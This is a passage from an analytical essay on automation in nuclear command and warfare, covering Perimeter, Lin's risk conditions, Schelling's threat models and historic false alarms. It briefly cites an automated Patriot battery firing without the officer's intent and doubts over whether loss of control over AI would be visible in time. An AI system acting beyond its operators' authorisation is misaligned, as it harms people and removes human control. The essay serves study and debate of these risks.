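The lack of accidental wars is also less reassuring than it seems. Braumoeller objects that most analyses claiming a decline in war ignore chance, because the number of wars varies from year to year even when the underlying risk doesn't. Likewise, if the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 1% a year, there would still be about a 47% chance of going 75 years without one. By the usual 95% standard, 75 years without such a war can't rule out a risk of nearly 4% a year. There is hardly any record of clashes between opposing AI systems.

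Those clashes may also be harder to explain away. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that a state will lose its rivals' trust if it can't explain why its system failed or guarantee that it won't fail again. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models playing rival states interpreted each other's accidents as deliberate.

Schelling's distinction applies well when leaders have days to respond and can talk to each other, but it is much less reassuring when they have minutes. With automatic responses, like the cyber defences described earlier, officials decide to counterattack when they approve the rule, long before they know what will trigger it.

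### Why war at machine speed keeps receding

The most dangerous systems may still be a long way off. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, notes that people have been predicting autonomous armies for more than 50 years, and suggests that war at machine speed may always remain a decade away. Lindsay treats AI as a way of making predictions with little effort, which are useful only with good data and somebody's judgment about what to do. For example, a program can forecast the chance of rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

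A ride-hailing company has standard maps, records of past trips and a clear aim, but a military at war often has none of these. Wars are rare and differ from each other, the enemy changes its behaviour to confuse the machine, and officials on the same side disagree about their goals. Lindsay therefore expects automation to work best in military work that most resembles office work, such as logistics and personnel. Even there, it will need more people to maintain and correct it.

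The computer scientist David Parnas made a similar case in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising on software for the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's planned automated system to shoot down ballistic missiles. The software had to rely on assumptions about enemy weapons that the enemy could change on the day of battle, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Parnas observed that military software becomes reliable through repairs in the field. The Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and in Vietnam people left debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers. A missile-defence battle lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs.

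Lindsay uses this example to show that the most ambitious systems may be impossible to build well. It also supports the critics' fears, because if a government built such a system anyway, the first real test might also be the last. Organisations do sometimes continue with such projects. Parnas reported that some people knew the software could not be built but wanted the work to go on because it might pay for good research.

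Some of the technical doubts are also out of date. One of the conditions that Lindsay says favour automation is that the task needs no long chains of reasoning, but newer models handle such reasoning far better. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, the average AI researcher expected algorithms to take about 45 years to conduct mathematical research, but it took less than ten. The obstacles that come from war itself, such as scarce data and an enemy who adapts, remain.

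The main reply to Lindsay is that fear of a faster rival will overcome caution. On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon, now the Department of War, issued three memoranda. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes them as part of an agenda for adopting AI at wartime speed. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes Secretary Pete Hegseth telling commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by how fast it adopts AI rather than by how reliable the AI is.

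A memorandum does not by itself produce a working system in the field, and if Lindsay is right, this wave will disappoint as well. Annett and Giordano report in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. His view supports Lindsay's account of the past, but it also shows that officials are trying to break the pattern.

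However, the critics' argument doesn't depend on whole armies of robots. A few fast components in an otherwise slow military could be enough to cause an irreversible failure, and some, such as close-in guns, have been in service for decades. This reply mostly succeeds, because slow adoption limits how many such systems exist but doesn't make any one of them easier to stop.

### Sorting applications by risk

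The sceptics' argument is stronger when they ask what a particular piece of software is for. Lin gives six conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear forces less risky. The table applies them to predictive maintenance and attack assessment. Predictive maintenance forecasts which parts will fail, so that crews can replace them just before they do. Attack assessment combines data from warning sensors to judge whether an attack is under way.

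| Lin's condition | Predictive maintenance | Attack assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually met: a crew wastes a good part, or a part fails early | Not met: a false alarm could lead to a nuclear launch |
| Businesses do something similar | Met: companies also forecast failures in their machines | No close equivalent |
| People have time to review the output | Often hours or days | Minutes |
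| People can check the output against the truth | Inspectors can examine the part | They can identify false alarms, perhaps too late, but have no real surprise attacks to test on |
| The rest of the system works without the AI | Crews can go back to a fixed replacement schedule | Only if operators can still read the original sensor data |
| Something can limit the worst result | Inspections and spare parts | Officers can reject the alarm before launch, but nobody can recall a missile afterwards |

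The more of Lin's conditions an application meets, the stronger the case for using it, though Lin doesn't combine them into a score because they measure different things. Several of the conditions directly affect whether people can correct a mistake. For example, operators notice an error sooner when they have a clear truth to check against, and they can then fall back on the system if it works without the AI.

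Automated attack assessment does badly even if the software works as designed. Lin's example is the American false alarm of November 1979, when someone loaded a training tape into a live warning computer. A realistic tape reproduces all the sensor data of a real attack, so an AI combining that data would almost certainly have reported one. Comparing sensors with each other doesn't help when a single tape imitates them all, so somebody has to look outside the data.

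Lin's conditions are a good guide for a government choosing among its own projects, but they are less useful for dangers that arise between governments. Lin describes an AI authorized to make non-nuclear attacks on a rival's satellites. The AI has no connection to nuclear command, but the satellites might also serve the rival's nuclear forces, and the rival could see their loss as a strategic threat. Software that finds submarines could be dangerous even if it made no mistakes. It would threaten the rival's second strike (nuclear retaliation by forces that have survived an attack), and so might tempt its owner to strike first.

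Limiting the worst result also depends on somebody recognising the failure in time. In their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Shanahan and Reiner say experts still disagree about whether a loss of control over AI would be visible before it mattered.

### Caution and overconfidence

Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who wrote the 2015 guide to autonomy with Scharre, questions whether states will put unreliable software in the most sensitive places, as people who expect AI to make nuclear crises more dangerous often assume. Militaries want their systems to work, and they test equipment strictly. They also like to keep full control of weapons of mass destruction, and leaders dislike limiting their own options in a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* similarly criticises the lack of empirical study of claims about AI's destabilising effects.

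Horowitz also doubts some of the specific threats to a second strike. Even if AI could locate every truck carrying a rival's nuclear missiles, the attacker would still have to pass the locations to its weapons and launch them, and by then the trucks would have moved. Tracking submarines would take a huge number of sensors, along with better batteries and smaller electronics.

Militaries may still be careless with new technology. Horowitz describes three stages in its use. At first people may trust it too much, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Later they may trust it too little even as it improves, as Union generals did in the American Civil War when they preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better breech-loading ones. With experience, trust comes to match performance. The danger is greatest in the first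 stage, when a military might rely on an immature algorithm for early warning.

For most equipment, this is a plausible route to safety. Nuclear warning is harder, because the model relies on experience and operators have none of real surprise attacks. People can also want a system to work without knowing whether it will. The F-22's engineers wanted its computers to keep working across the International Date Line, but they failed when the aircraft crossed it.

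Horowitz concedes that there is too little evidence for even a weak empirical claim about AI's effect on nuclear stability, but predicts that governments more confident in their second strike will take fewer risks, because they gain less from dangerous kinds of automation. That would help explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for putting AI into core nuclear functions. Russia, which sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's, has described an uncrewed nuclear torpedo called Poseidon, although experts dispute its progress. North Korea and Pakistan might be similarly tempted. A government that expects to lose its leaders in the first minutes of a war may even decide that an automatic trigger for retaliation is worth the risk.

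## The case for making retaliation impossible to call off

The threat of nuclear retaliation is hard to believe because once a country's cities are destroyed, firing back saves nobody who lived in them. An attacker might gamble that the survivors would hold back, or that nobody with the authority to order a reply would still be alive. Supporters of automatic retaliation want to rule out both possibilities. They see irreversibility as useful because a threat is more credible when the country making it cannot back out.

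### Schelling on giving up control

The reasoning comes largely from *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, in which Schelling (1980) begins with haggling. He imagines a culture where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer who would pay more for a house says "$16,000, cross my heart", and the seller must accept or lose the sale. The buyer wins by giving up the freedom to raise the offer, but only if the seller knows about the promise. If the two bargain by letter, each may sign a binding offer before the other's arrives. The sale then fails because their prices don't match and neither can change theirs.

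Schelling applied the idea to American troops stationed in Europe, whose presence was meant to convince Soviet leaders that the United States could not stay out of a war there. Militaries are reluctant to put destruct devices in deployed missiles for a similar reason, since an enemy might learn to trigger them.

However, Schelling also described an uncertain kind of threat, "the threat that leaves something to chance", whose maker does not fully control what happens. For example, a driver picks up a hitchhiker, who pulls a gun. The driver accelerates to a dangerous speed and refuses to slow down until the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker knows that the driver doesn't want to crash, but at that speed they may crash anyway. A small war between nuclear powers can deter in the same way, because each step makes a larger war more likely even if neither government would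 choose one.

The driver also runs the risk of crashing before the hitchhiker has time to comply. Schelling included this risk in a simple model. Suppose the target of a threat gains 1 by defying it, but loses X if punishment follows. If π is the chance that defiance brings punishment, the target does better to comply when

π > 1/(1 + X).

The threatener gains 1 if the target complies and loses Y if the punishment happens. Suppose the punishment can also happen by accident, with probability aπ, so that a more certain threat is also more prone to accidents. The threat is then worth making only when

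(1 − aπ) − aπY > 0, or π < 1/(a(1 + Y)).

Suppose, for illustration, that each side would lose 99 times as much in a nuclear war as it could gain from the dispute. A threat that carries more than a 1% chance of war is then enough to deter. If a is 5%, the threatener comes out ahead with any threat that carries between a 1% and a 20% chance of war. A threat of certain war has an expected result of −4, compared with 0 for making no threat.

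In this model the best threat is the smallest one that works, and a very small chance of nuclear war may be enough. The model therefore gives little support to a machine that makes retaliation certain. The case for such a machine is stronger if an attacker believes that a surprise strike would almost eliminate the chance of retaliation, and Soviet planners feared such a strike.

### How Perimeter worked

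Soviet designers conceived a system called Perimeter in the 1970s, to stop a sudden attack from paralysing their nuclear forces. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described it from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. Its nickname was Dead Hand. The journalist Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, gave another account, part of which appears in IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*. Together with a summary by the political scientists Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, these accounts give roughly the following sequence:

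1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the highest Soviet military body, switched the system on. It did so by sending a radio station near Moscow part of the code that unlocked the missiles.
2. Sensors measuring radiation, ground tremors and air pressure looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
3. If they found any, the system checked whether it still had a link to the General Staff. If the link was working and no further signs of attack appeared for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, the system shut down, on the assumption that someone was still alive to give orders.
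4. If the link was dead, authority to launch passed to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.
5. A launch order went by a buried antenna to sites as far as 600 miles away, which fired rockets carrying radio transmitters.
6. During a flight of about 30 minutes, these rockets passed over the missile fields and signalled the nuclear missiles to fire, without any action by local crews.

American intelligence watched a test of the last two steps on November 13, 1984, but the test looked like two ordinary missile launches 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the first was a communications rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar test site. It relayed the order to an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

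The accounts disagree about the fourth step. In Thompson's account of Perimeter, the person on duty, who might have been a senior minister or a 25-year-old junior officer, had to decide whether to press the button. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, mentions three duty officers and says the system entered service in 1985. Blair says that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and the equipment did everything else, including forming the launch order, which left the team with hardly any decision to make. If Thompson is right, the person on duty could have refused to launch after a false detection, but would have had little to go on, with the General Staff silent and the sensors indicating an explosion.

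Blair reports that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders had authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. These closely resemble Perimeter's conditions, but the commanders had to judge for themselves whether the conditions were met.

Nobody outside the Russian government seems to know exactly what state Perimeter is in. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News that it was still in place but on lower alert (*Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*). Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* reproduces a report of an interview with Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of Russia's missile forces, under a headline saying that Perimeter had been modernised. When Vladimir Putin urged officials to keep upgrading nuclear command systems, The Moscow Times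 (2020) mentioned reports of a system that would launch missiles automatically, a description closer to Blair's than to Thompson's. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that Perimeter may still be active in some form.

### How assured retaliation could buy time

Perimeter may have made it safer for Soviet leaders to wait, because a leader who knew that retaliation was guaranteed would feel less pressure to launch early in a crisis. Thompson writes that the Soviets "built a system to deter themselves". Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces, told him that the system removed "unique responsibility from high politicians and the military". WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* quotes a passage in which Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, another of Thompson's sources, say that Perimeter was never meant as a traditional doomsday machine.

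Under launch on warning, a leader who relies on missiles in silos has to act within minutes, before anyone can be sure that the alarm is real. If the country can retaliate even after an attack, the leader can wait to see whether any warheads land. A false alarm would then become clear within about half an hour, when nothing explodes, and could be corrected before any missiles are launched in response.

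A leader in this position faces the same trade-off as a ship's captain deciding whether to hold fire, except that waiting risks the country's ability to retaliate. Suppose a leader is 95% sure of an attack and thinks that losing this ability would be as bad as launching at a country that has not attacked. Waiting is then better only if the chance of losing the ability by waiting is below about 5%. A leader who depends on silos may think the chance is far higher and launch, while one who trusts Perimeter may think it is near zero and wait.

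That confidence could also calm the other side. A rival that knows a leader doesn't need to rush has less reason to fear a hasty strike or to launch one itself. This would weaken the mutual fear that Schelling examined in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958).

This is the best argument for Perimeter, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from former insiders, who may have wanted to make the system look good, and none of their accounts describes a crisis in which a Soviet leader held off launching because of Perimeter. The well-known Soviet false alarm of September 1983 came before the system entered service. Blair also wrote that in 1993 Russia still kept thousands of warheads ready for immediate launch, so its leaders could still have launched quickly even though Perimeter gave them a reason to wait.

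A country can also gain this extra time without automating anything, by having forces and orders that survive an attack. Missile submarines at sea give a leader much the same reason to wait, if someone with authority can still reach them. Perimeter adds time only before the first explosion. If the leaders then die, only the people in the bunker might still correct a mistake, and on Blair's account they have almost no part in the decision.

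### A proposal for an American system

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, argued that the United States might need an automated response of its own. In the 1950s, Soviet bombers would have taken hours to reach American targets, and missiles later cut this to half an hour or less. Lowther and McGiffin quote a RAND engineer who said a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection until very late and could destroy parts of the command system before a president gave any order.

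They set out four ways to respond:

- The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for example by putting land-based missiles on trucks and trains, and decide on its reply afterwards.
- It could improve its intelligence and strike first when it saw an attack coming.
- It could place missiles close to its rivals so that they faced the same time pressure, in the hope that they would then agree to arms control.
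- It could build a command system based on AI. The president would approve responses in advance, and the AI would detect an attack, choose one of the approved responses and direct the forces to carry it out.

Lowther and McGiffin did not insist on the fourth option. They mainly complained that existing plans ignored the shrinking time for decisions. They also admitted that AI has failed many times, and that nuclear war offers no equivalent of the repeated games from which a program learned Go. Within a month, O'Brien replied in *Whither Skynet?* (2019) that an American dead hand should "remain a dead issue".

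The case for the proposed American system is weakened by one difference from Perimeter: it would choose a response based on its own assessment of incoming weapons, so it could act on a false warning. Perimeter looked for nuclear explosions, which are fairly hard to mistake for anything else. Acting on incoming weapons would also give up the extra time that is Perimeter's main attraction. The American system would speed up launch on warning, with software making the decision instead of the president.

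Lowther and McGiffin object to the first option because the country would have to accept the deaths of many Americans, and perhaps of its leaders, before it retaliated. But a faster launch would not save those people either. It could save missiles in their silos and might discourage an attack, though forces that survive an attack could discourage one too. Such forces would also give a person time to find out whether the attack was real. The remaining drawbacks are the cost and a radical change to existing plans.

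### Testing automated threats on members of Parliament

Automated threats could be used to deter an attack on one's own country, and Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether they could also help an aggressor. The experiments were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. The results first appeared in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025), and a journal published a revised version in January 2026.

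The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and Putin publicly threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version Putin keeps the final decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the NATO action. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system is switched on.

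The first experiment told people outright that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed this line from the two later experiments because it might have exaggerated the effect. Members of the public each read one of the two versions, but the MPs read both, in random order, because there were so few of them. The table shows the effect of automating the threat compared with leaving the decision to Putin.

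| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear change (about 39% for both) |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | Down, but not statistically significant | Down about 9 points |
| Belief that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake | Up more than 13 points | Up | No clear change (26% and 28%) |

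Automation made the threat more believable to the public, but it clearly reduced the public's willingness to fight in only one of the two samples. The MPs did not find the threat any more believable, yet they became less willing to fight. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a machine they could not bargain with, or may have thought it would give them a better excuse for backing down. The experiments did not test either explanation.

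The threat also produced a backlash. Compared with a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, explicit nuclear threats made people in the first public sample more afraid of Russia, more willing to increase military spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons. Automated threats did not provoke a significantly stronger backlash than explicit threats under Putin's control, so people were reacting mainly to the nuclear threat itself.

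Another result counts against automation as a tool of coercion. A threat gives people a reason to comply only if complying makes them safer. In the first sample, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use after defiance by 12.3 points, and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch even without defiance by slightly more. So backing down appeared to add no more to people's safety under the automated threat than under the ordinary one. Automation still made them less willing to fight, perhaps because they were more frightened overall.

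The experiments provide little evidence about Perimeter, which was built to avenge a nuclear attack rather than to protect an invasion. They also told every participant that the automated system was real, which removed the large practical problem of getting others to believe it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and firmly advise NATO countries against building such systems. They recommend stronger second-strike forces, which would give governments less reason to automate, and a treaty banning automated launch, although they doubt that anyone could verify it.

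### Accidents, secrecy and imitation

Blair thought it impossible to know the risk that Perimeter would launch by accident, but said that it clearly rises in a crisis. Perimeter must be switched on before it can launch, which protects against accidents in peacetime but not when tension is highest. The other safeguards may also fail together. As an illustration, if a false sign of an explosion and a broken link to the General Staff each happened on one day in 1,000, independently, they would coincide on one day in a million. But a heavy conventional attack might both shake the sensors and cut the link. If the link failed on one in ten of the days with a false sign, the two would coincide on one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often. The failures are least likely to be independent during a war, when the system would be on.

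Secrecy creates a different problem, because a threat cannot deter someone who has never heard of it. When Thompson told James Woolsey, a former director of the CIA, about Perimeter, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Lowther and McGiffin say that the United States did learn of the system and signalled through its nuclear doctrine that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. If so, Perimeter had some effect, but only after the United States learned of it. Secrecy is less of a problem for the claim that Perimeter restrained Soviet leaders, since only they had to know about it.

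Revealing such a system also has drawbacks. Schelling noted that the evidence needed to prove a threat may help the other side defeat it. A government that showed its rivals where the bunker was and how the sensors worked would tell them what to attack or imitate. Schwartz and Horowitz expect states to keep their software secret for this reason, and point out that a state could also bluff about having an automated system. An opponent who suspected a bluff might then cross the line and trigger a real system.

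The danger could be worse still if other countries copied an American system. Lowther and McGiffin use Perimeter as a precedent for an American system, and Russia or China could use an American system as a precedent for their own, even though Washington and Beijing have informally agreed to keep machines out of nuclear decisions. Two equally accident-prone systems would nearly double the yearly chance of an accidental war, even if neither made the other more likely to fail. The two governments would also resemble Schelling's bargainers whose letters cross in the post. Each would have committed itself in order to make the other back down, and after an accidental launch there might be no one left on either side who could call off the retaliation.

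Critics of military automation, sceptics of the nuclear comparison and supporters of automatic retaliation disagree on four points that evidence can help to settle. The first is whether people will catch errors in time. Critics think some will come to light too late, sceptics expect people to catch nearly all of them, and supporters say assured retaliation gives leaders longer to do so. The second is escalation. Critics fear machines will escalate a conflict faster than people would, sceptics expect governments to hold back, and supporters hope the danger itself will be a deterrent. The third is human approval, which sceptics count on as a safeguard. Critics doubt it helps when a person has only minutes and the machine's own output to go on, and supporters worry that an enemy could prevent it by killing the leaders. The fourth is whether anyone can trust a mechanism for halting an attack.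 Critics want one on both sides, sceptics expect engineers to provide it, and supporters fear an enemy could exploit it.

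## What past false alarms and mistaken attacks show

American missile-warning crews deal with false alarms constantly, so there is some evidence on whether people catch errors in time. In 1980 the United States assessed missile warnings at four command posts: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which received data from every warning satellite and radar; Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles; the Pentagon's command centre; and a backup in Maryland. When something looked like a launch, duty officers at these posts held a missile display conference. If they saw a possible threat, more senior officers joined them in a threat assessment conference. If the threat persisted, a missile attack conference would bring in the president.

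After two false alarms in June 1980, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) reported in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* how often officers had met to assess warnings. From January 1979 to June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine display conferences, another 147 about possible threats to North America, and four threat assessment conferences. They had never held a missile attack conference.

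Real objects, rather than computer faults, triggered two of those four meetings. In October 1979 a radar picked up a spent rocket falling out of orbit and generated a false launch report. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how the news reached William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes before the reported missile would strike. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired missiles in an exercise, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), Odom told Brzezinski that the conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles would land in Kamchatka.

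### Five nuclear false alarms

| Alarm | Error | Time to correction | What was already under way | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thule, Greenland, October 1960 | A new radar mistook echoes from the moon for missiles | Short, though accounts differ | A report of an attack had reached NORAD | Officers doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York |
| NORAD, November 1979 | A simulated Soviet attack appeared on live displays | 8 minutes | Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off | Satellites and radars showed no launches |
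| NORAD, June 1980 | A faulty chip inserted false missile counts into messages | Minutes to reject the data, 33 to end the alert | Bomber crews started engines and a command aircraft took off | Sensors showed no launches, and the displays disagreed |
| Near Moscow, September 1983 | Satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for missile launches | Minutes | The alarm awaited a duty officer's report to superiors | The officer distrusted it, and ground radar showed nothing |
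| Norway, January 1995 | Russian radar crews mistook a research rocket for a possible submarine missile | Minutes | Boris Yeltsin had activated his nuclear briefcase | The rocket flew away from Russia |

In each case people caught the error before anyone gave a launch order, though not always in the same way. Popular accounts have exaggerated several of the stories.

The Thule radar located objects by timing the echoes of its pulses. An echo from the moon takes about two and a half seconds to return, and by then the radar had sent many more pulses. The equipment matched the echoes to these later pulses, placing the moon much closer than it was. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), published with a set of declassified documents, people quickly realized that the report was false.

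In 1979, engineers were testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the regular displays, causing a false alarm. According to the U.S. Space Force, the test was meant to run on an offline backup system. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Lin and many others trace the alarm to a training tape loaded by mistake, an account the National Security Archive calls a distortion.

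The staff could not immediately tell that the displayed attack was false, according to a declassified memorandum published by the National Security Archive. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes what looked like an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and missiles. The archive gives the number of missiles as 1,400. The test data appeared for three minutes, according to *November 9, 1979*, an entry on an Air Force history site, and NORAD needed eight minutes to be confident that no attack was under way.

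The best-known story about the November 1979 alarm may actually describe the alarm of June 3, 1980. Robert Gates, a later Secretary of Defense, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) dates the calls to November 1979, as the National Security Archive did in 2012. Kimball (2019) gives an almost identical account but dates them to June 3, 1980. The June date fits better, because that alarm began before half past two in the morning, a display showed 2,020 missiles, and Odom wrote of listening to the conference call that night. Gates's account is also secondhand, since he heard the story from Brzezinski.

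### June 1980, minute by minute

NORAD constantly sent a test message to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. A faulty chip that cost less than 50 cents began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD had no display showing what it was sending, so its staff couldn't see the error.

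*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs a timeline from declassified records, which disagree on some details. At 2:25 a.m. on June 3, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. At 2:27 SAC's duty controller sent bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected a launch, and by 2:29 the crews had orders to switch off the engines but stay aboard. Two minutes later the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles at 2:37, and soon afterwards 220 long-range missiles that had supposedly already landed.

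Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts rejected the data within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were receiving data showing different attacks. But the alert continued. The Pentagon's duty officer called a display conference at 2:39 and raised it to a threat assessment conference at 2:49. The senators describe this escalation as a way to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat, an explanation Podvig finds far too generous.

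The higher-level conference also set off its own precautions. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific at 2:51, 11 minutes after NORAD had assessed the information as false. People had stopped believing the alarm within minutes, but they kept acting on it for half an hour, until the conference ended at 2:57 and SAC ended its alert a minute later.

Three days later, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false missile warnings recurred. SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. According to Podvig's reconstruction, the other posts ended their conference after four minutes, while SAC stayed on alert for another 13. The Air Force then told SAC's duty officer to compare NORAD's messages with direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. NORAD also removed the space for the number of missiles from the test message.

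Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because senior leaders would have had to approve many more steps before any bomber left on an attack. Huessy uses their findings in *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report* to rebut the claim that false warnings nearly led to war. But GAO, the audit office of Congress, testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close" to reacting prematurely.

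The senators were right that the United States was far from launching. Crews could switch off their engines, and the president had not even joined a call. But a precaution that is easy to reverse can look to another country like preparation for an attack. Reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might raise their own and start a chain reaction. An official could only say they hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already written to President Jimmy Carter that the 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

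The faulty chip's error was also fairly easy to catch because its output was absurd. The 1979 simulation was coherent and appeared at several command posts at once, so the crews had to rely on the sensors. Podvig asks what would have happened in 1980 if the operators had seen an assessment from a sophisticated AI instead of random numbers. Calling NORAD might not have settled the matter if nobody there knew how the software had reached its conclusion.

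### What Petrov and Yeltsin could have done

In September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when the Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* (Malvisi, 2026) gives the popular version, in which Petrov broke protocol by refusing to report a confirmed strike because he thought a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles.

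That reasoning was sensible, but Petrov also had other evidence. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes that he distrusted the satellites and that ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. He had good reason to distrust the satellites. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) explains that the satellite system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, and that Petrov spent most of his time adjusting its software. An officer who had only used the system might have trusted it more.

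Petrov, often called the man who saved the world, could not launch anything himself. His job was to report to superiors, who would have reported to the country's leaders. Blair believed that the leaders, with only a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated. Other specialists answer that Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, in which case leaders could have checked a false report against whether any warheads landed. Even so, the timing made the alarm more dangerous. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) places it in a period of high tension, when the United States was preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe.

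In January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a large rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia, but the notice never reached the radar crews, who saw what looked like a missile launched from a submarine. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The briefcase let him talk to commanders as well as authorise a launch, so activating it did not mean he was about to attack. Popular accounts that say he was minutes from launching go beyond the evidence.

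### Mistakes that nobody stopped

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew, who were also fighting Iranian gunboats, thought the airliner was an F-14 fighter descending toward them. The captain could have held fire at any point until the missile launch, about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

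The ship's combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing. The Navy's investigation found that crew members under stress had misread the data because they expected an attack. This was the reverse of the 1983 case, in which a person corrected a machine's error. The system's design also contributed, because its large displays did not show altitude, so people had to read the numbers from smaller consoles and pass them on.

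Two Patriot shootdowns of friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq began with software errors. On March 23, a battery shot down a British Tornado and killed both its crew. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on radar, the battery received no valid identification signal, and the operators had about a minute to decide. The Army did not learn enough from this in the next ten days to prevent a second shootdown. On April 2, another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot, after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. By Scharre's account in *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to a ready state while the system was in automatic mode, and it fired, though the officer had not meant to commit to an attack. A Pentagon advisory panel later criticised how far the crews had learned to trust the software, a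 case of automation bias.

Of these mistakes, India's is the most comparable to a nuclear launch because it involved a missile fired at a nuclear-armed rival. On March 9, 2022, an Indian BrahMos cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near Mian Channu. It carried no warhead and killed nobody. The flight lasted about seven minutes, and nobody stopped it. India admitted the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. An inquiry then found that officers had departed from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed three of them. The equipment allowed a handling error to cause the launch, but the launch was not an automated decision to attack.

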